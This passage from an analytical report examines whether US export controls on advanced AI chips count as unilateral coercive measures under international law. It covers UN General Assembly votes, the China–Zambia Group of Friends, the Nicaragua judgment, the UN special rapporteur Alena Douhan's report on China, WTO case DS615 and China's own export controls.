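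There appears to be no published estimate of how much of the computing gap comes from the controls and how much from cost, electricity and skills. In paragraph 15 of 78/311, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report that could have helped, on the "unique challenges" developing countries face in AI capacity-building, for the session that began in September 2025. But it asked for this "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the Secretary-General could include the answer in another report. No separate report seems to have been published.

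In July 2025 the Secretary-General published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, which is easy to mistake for the missing document but is a different one. According to the United Nations text, member states requested the report in the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on technology that they adopted in September 2024. The report discusses how to pay for a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in every country, a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

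The claim of exclusion therefore fits some countries much better than others. China counts itself as a developing country and has the money, power and engineers to use far more advanced chips than it can legally buy. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil can also attract large data centres, so the November 2026 rule is a real constraint on them. The controls limit the poorest countries much less, if at all, than cost and infrastructure do. They could still hurt those countries indirectly by leaving Chinese cloud companies with less computing power to offer them, but it is hard to say how large this effect is.

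### The Group of Friends

China's main follow-up to the resolution at the UN is the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and Zambia set up the group to help carry out the resolution, according to Lingua Sinica, a project that tracks Chinese influence on media and information abroad. The two countries launched it in New York on 3 December 2024, the day after the Bureau issued its package on chip manufacturing. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, attended the launch, China Daily reported in *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*.

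The group is informal and does not seem to have published a membership list. Attendance is a poor guide to membership, because a government can send a diplomat to listen without joining. The attendance figures are also hard to compare, because some count countries and others count people. CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reports more than 70 countries at an event in May 2025, while Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports more than 120 individual representatives at a meeting on 5 May 2026.

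At the 2026 meeting, Fu reported that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. He announced another workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, to be held in Zhejiang at the end of that month with the UN's economic and social affairs department. This training is useful but small in scale, with about one participant for every UN member state. Fu called for more international cooperation on computing power but did not report that the group had supplied any. Global Issues reported in July 2026 that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a separate UN-supported network for AI capacity-building.

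The group would be an obvious place for China to raise the chip controls, but there is no public sign that it has. In published accounts, Fu came closest at the May 2025 event, where he spoke of the right of developing countries to use AI "on an equal footing", according to China Daily. A year later he warned against AI becoming a game for rich countries, and again did not mention export controls. At the same meeting, Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, asked for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to Zambia's mission to the UN.

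## Do the controls meet the legal description of a unilateral coercive measure?

An ordinary licence requirement for chips bound for China probably does not meet the usual description of a unilateral coercive measure, because the United States has not said what China would have to change to get the chips. The rules that press third countries to police their own chip trade come closer to meeting it. No tribunal has decided whether any of the controls breaks international law, which is mostly a question of trade law.

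### Where the test comes from

The usual starting point is the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970. It bars states from using economic or political measures to coerce another state in order to obtain "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights" and to secure advantages from it. On this wording, the coercing state must want something from its target.

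In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether US economic pressure on Nicaragua breached the principle of non-intervention. The United States had stopped its aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar imports by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. The Court held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. But it did not regard these measures as a breach of that principle. It addressed the point in one sentence, so the judgment gives little guidance on when economic pressure becomes unlawful intervention.

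The Court added that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it wants to, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. The United States had such a treaty with Nicaragua, and the Court found that the embargo violated it. The ruling is a problem for China's broader claim, since the embargo was far more sweeping than the chip controls. It also shows that China has a better argument under the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which bind both countries.

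The General Assembly takes up economic coercion against developing countries every two years. In its latest resolution, it urged states to eliminate unilateral measures that relevant UN organs have not authorised "or that are inconsistent with the principles of international law", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Because of the "or", a literal reading would cover almost every export licence requirement, since governments don't ask the UN before imposing one. Li (2025), in *Opening Remarks at International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*, described the Assembly's appeals more narrowly, as covering measures "not in accordance with international law and the UN Charter".

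Together these texts suggest four elements: a state acts without Security Council authority, puts economic pressure on another state, wants it to change a policy, and breaches international law. If the definition includes the breach, a government that uses the label to prove a measure is illegal is arguing in a circle, but a definition without it would cover a great deal of lawful conduct. Britain's human rights ambassador, Sanders, objected in *UN Human Rights Council 61* that if every autonomous measure counts as unlawful or coercive, nobody can tell lawful measures from "genuinely abusive practices".

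### How states voted

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic coercion, Second Committee, November 2023 | 132 | 8 | 42 |
| International day against coercive measures, plenary, June 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Economic coercion, Second Committee, November 2025 | 123 | 15 | 39 |
| Economic coercion, plenary, December 2025 | 127 | 14 | 38 |

The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records how each country voted in November 2025. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand and Ukraine voted against, as they had in 2023. Argentina, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Paraguay, Poland and Romania joined them. The other 21 members of the European Union abstained, along with Japan and South Korea.

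Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil all voted for the resolution. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security added all five to its chip licensing rules, so they could cite their votes in objecting to those rules. But they did not vote on chips. Neither chips nor AI appears in UN accounts of the resolution, and the countries that spoke about their own experience in 2023 included Cuba, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, which face much broader sanctions. Spain said then that EU members had objections to the text but abstained because it mattered to many of their partners, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality*.

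Fewer governments have joined China's own statements on the subject. In *Joint Statement on Unilateral Coercive Measures*, Fu (2025) spoke for 28 states in the General Assembly's human rights committee, including Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Russia.

### Three kinds of control

The United States imposed all of its chip controls without Security Council authority, and all of them put economic pressure on someone. The disagreement is about their purpose and whether they are lawful.

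The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, but it has not named a policy that China could change to get them. When it eased the rules in January 2026, it set conditions for exporters and buyers but not for the Chinese government.

The best evidence of coercion comes from trade negotiations. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, was part of the same deal. A government that will trade a restriction for a concession is using the restriction as leverage, whatever it first intended. But the United States wanted relief from China's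 own export restrictions, so American officials could say they were responding to Chinese pressure.

The purpose of an Entity List entry depends on why the Bureau listed the organisation. In October 2019 it listed 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, over repression in Xinjiang. Listing them for that reason implies a demand that the repression stop, and China calls such demands interference in its internal affairs. Listing a company because it supplies the Chinese military implies no comparable demand.

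The description better fits the Bureau's 2022 threat to list Chinese companies if their government kept blocking American checks. Under that threat, China began allowing more checks, and that December the Bureau removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from a lesser watch list. Still, asking to verify what happens to exported goods is a modest demand that hardly seems to subordinate China's sovereign rights.

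The controls also bind third countries. In November 2026 the Bureau demanded that governments stop tolerating evasion and threatened to penalize those that didn't. Malaysia had already started requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, after Washington pressed it over smuggling. It is therefore easier to show that the United States intended to change Malaysia's policy than that it intended to change China's.

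A separate argument that such rules are unlawful concerns their reach abroad. A state can generally regulate its own territory and nationals, but the United States claims authority over some foreign-made chips because American technology went into them. China told the General Assembly in June 2025 that unilateral coercive measures place one country's domestic law above international law and the laws of others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*.

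American allies have made a similar complaint. In 1982 the Reagan administration applied export controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and the European Community protested that this was unlawful. That September a Dutch court held that international law did not allow the controls to apply to the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, and ordered the subsidiary to deliver its goods. The United States withdrew the controls within five months of imposing them. A national court's ruling does not bind other states, but it supports China's objection. The objection is strongest against a rule that stops a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling to a Chinese customer, and weaker against conditions on chips that American exporters ship abroad, which resemble the conditions many governments place on arms sales.

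### Is denying a capability the same as coercing a policy?

On the narrow view, coercion requires a demand. Refusing to sell chips leaves China free to set its own AI policy, though it makes that policy more expensive to carry out. The Government of China described coercion similarly in its 2025 submission. That description is hard to reconcile with its diplomats' complaint that the United States simply wants to contain China, because containment need not involve a demand.

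A broader view of coercion has some support from Britain, an American ally. In a 2022 speech about cyberattacks, its attorney general, Suella Braverman, argued that a state can also act coercively by depriving another of control over matters it is entitled to decide. China could argue that the chip controls deprive it of control over its industrial policy. It could also argue, with some justification, that a permanent restriction is worse for the target than one it can end by giving in.

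Venezuela's foreign minister, Yván Gil Pinto, came close to this position in the June 2025 debate. Speaking for a group of states that includes China, he said coercive measures had become a means of unfair competition, used to "eliminate competitors" and keep developing countries as suppliers of raw materials, according to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial *General Assembly* transcript.

The broader view is hard to reconcile with *Nicaragua*. If a complete trade embargo did not unlawfully take away Nicaragua's freedom to choose, a refusal to sell one class of product is unlikely to take away China's. An export control also differs from a cyberattack because it withholds something the target wants to buy rather than disabling something it already has. This distinction is strong for American goods but weaker when a foreign company is willing to sell and its own government would allow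 the sale.

### What Alena Douhan found in China

Alena Douhan, a Belarusian international lawyer, visited China from 6 to 17 May 2024 as the UN's special rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures. The Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, and their findings do not bind states. In *Visit to China*, Douhan (2024) concluded that unilateral sanctions against China violate international law and "therefore" constitute unilateral coercive measures. She called on governments to lift them.

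She wrote very little about chips, so this is a weaker endorsement of China's charge than it sounds. In one sentence, she reported that Chinese technology companies had concerns about US export controls on equipment "including semiconductors and microchips", and about pressure on companies elsewhere to follow suit. Her evidence was her meetings with the companies. She did not discuss the October 2022 rules, their thresholds or their effect on AI.

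Her legal test is more useful than her conclusion. She accepts that a state may take unfriendly measures that violate none of its obligations, which lawyers call "retortion". It may also take countermeasures, which would normally be unlawful but respond to another state's breach. These must be necessary, proportionate and aimed at getting the other state to comply. She treats tariffs and investment policies as lawful if they are consistent with WTO rules and other treaties.

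If the same reasoning applies to export controls, chip licences are coercive measures only when they break a trade rule or some other obligation. She noted that WTO panels have read the security exception narrowly, but she did not analyse how it applies to chips. She also argued that the US declaration of a national emergency over China was invalid, but that argument doesn't apply to the chip rules, because the Bureau writes them under the Export Control Reform Act, which does not depend on the declaration.

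Douhan found that sanctions "appear not to have a serious adverse impact on employment at the macro level", given the size of China's economy. But companies told her of rapid layoffs, in some cases of more than half the workforce, and of smaller firms going bankrupt. She took the total workforce figure from the Chinese labour ministry and much of the rest from interviews with affected businesses. These sources are reasonable for what companies experienced, but they are poor evidence of how much harm the chip controls caused, because she also covered sanctions over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and trade with Russia and did not separate the effects.

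### Her critics

Critics focused on Douhan's independence and on what she left out about human rights. Before the final report appeared, a writer whom China had sanctioned in 2021 said in Just Security's *UN Human Rights Expert Extends Chinese Government's Impunity* that Douhan's preliminary statement made broad claims with few facts. The writer also complained that Douhan ignored the UN human rights office's 2022 findings on Xinjiang and China's own sanctions on foreign academics and politicians. She had written to Douhan about such cases before the visit and received only an acknowledgement.

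Douhan partly answered this in the final report, perhaps unintentionally. She noted that China had reportedly targeted more than a hundred foreign people and organisations, and asked it to review its lists, particularly the entries for academics and family members. She still did not discuss the 2022 findings.

The campaign group UN Watch, in *Today* (2024), pointed out that Douhan's office had received $200,000 from China in 2021 and called her visits to several sanctioned countries propaganda. The payment is a fair reason to read her work carefully, though special rapporteurs receive no salary and the money does not show that her legal reasoning is wrong. Neither critic examined what she wrote about semiconductors, and she does not appear to have replied publicly to either of them.

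### What the United States has said in reply

American diplomats defend sanctions in general. According to the United Nations, the US delegate said before the 2023 vote that sanctions were a legitimate way to pursue foreign policy and national security, and that his government's sanctions had specific aims such as a return to the rule of law. In June 2025 another US delegate told the plenary that autonomous sanctions help counter terrorism, organised crime and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The aim of countering the spread of these weapons overlaps with the Bureau's reasons for the chip rules, but the published summary of his remarks does not mention chips.

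Governments that defend sanctions often say openly that they want to change behaviour. Lithuania (2025) told the Second Committee that EU sanctions are meant to "put pressure on decision-makers" to end violations, and argued that this is lawful. This defence fits the chip controls badly, because the American case for them is mostly that they keep dangerous technology away from a rival, which doesn't require the rival to change its behaviour.

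US representatives have not answered China's complaint in the Security Council's AI debates. The American delegate did not address it in July 2023. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, used his speech to reject international control of AI and seems not to have responded to Ma Zhaoxu's remarks about fences and supply chains. China did not name the United States, which made the complaint easier to ignore.

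The United States has not explained at the UN why a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence when an American competitor in the same country may not need one, or how maintaining "technological superiority" differs from holding back a competitor. It has also signalled that it would give little weight to the General Assembly's view on these questions. In 2023 its delegate said that trade language adopted by the Assembly has no relevance for US trade policy.

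### The trade complaint and the security exception

China filed its WTO complaint, DS615, on 12 December 2022. It argued, among other things, that the licensing rules restrict exports in breach of Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and discriminate against China in breach of Article I. The United States agreed to consultations but maintained that the WTO cannot judge national security matters. A complainant can normally ask for a panel after 60 days, but China does not appear to have done so, and the case seems to have stayed in consultations for almost four years.

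China has a plausible claim under GATT Article XI, which covers export licences as well as quotas and bans. The difficulty is Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

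The United States says each state judges for itself whether the security exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed with that position. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, but left Russia considerable freedom to decide what was necessary. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

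The United States could defend the chip controls by pointing to the chips' military uses and its tense relations with China. It would have more trouble justifying restrictions on sales to purely civilian companies. The 25% fee on H200 sales makes the defence harder still, because a payment to the US government does not stop a chip from being used in a weapons programme.

Even a WTO ruling in China's favor might do it little good. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Douhan urged states to stop blocking appointments. Another route would be an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on coercive measures in general, which Eritrea suggested in June 2025.

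### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports for strategic reasons. On 3 December 2024, the day after the US issued its package on chip manufacturing, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025 it required licences to export seven rare earths. In October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It also singled out exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. In November 2025 it suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade truce.

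Canada raised the general point in June 2025, when its delegate said that several supporters of the international day were applying double standards because they imposed autonomous sanctions themselves.

In October 2025, China's commerce ministry answered criticism of its rare earth rules. It said the controls were lawful, that they were not export bans, and that it would approve applications for legitimate civilian use. It cited the military uses of rare earths and the need to prevent proliferation. It also accused the United States of double standards, saying the US control list covered more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900.

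These are fair points about the scale of the two systems, but they closely resemble the American defence of the chip controls. The United States also requires licences, cites military uses and approves some civilian sales. If national security can justify China's rule on foreign-made magnets, China needs another reason to reject the same justification for the American rule on foreign-made chips.

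One possible reason is that China was responding to an earlier wrong. Its December 2024 ban targeted the United States and could perhaps qualify as a countermeasure, but only if the American controls were unlawful. The October 2025 rules are harder to defend this way, because they also bound companies in countries that had done nothing to China. Douhan thought China's laws against foreign sanctions mostly met international standards, but she reminded Beijing that countermeasures are allowed only in response to a breach of international obligations, and only against those whose conduct is attributable to the government responsible.
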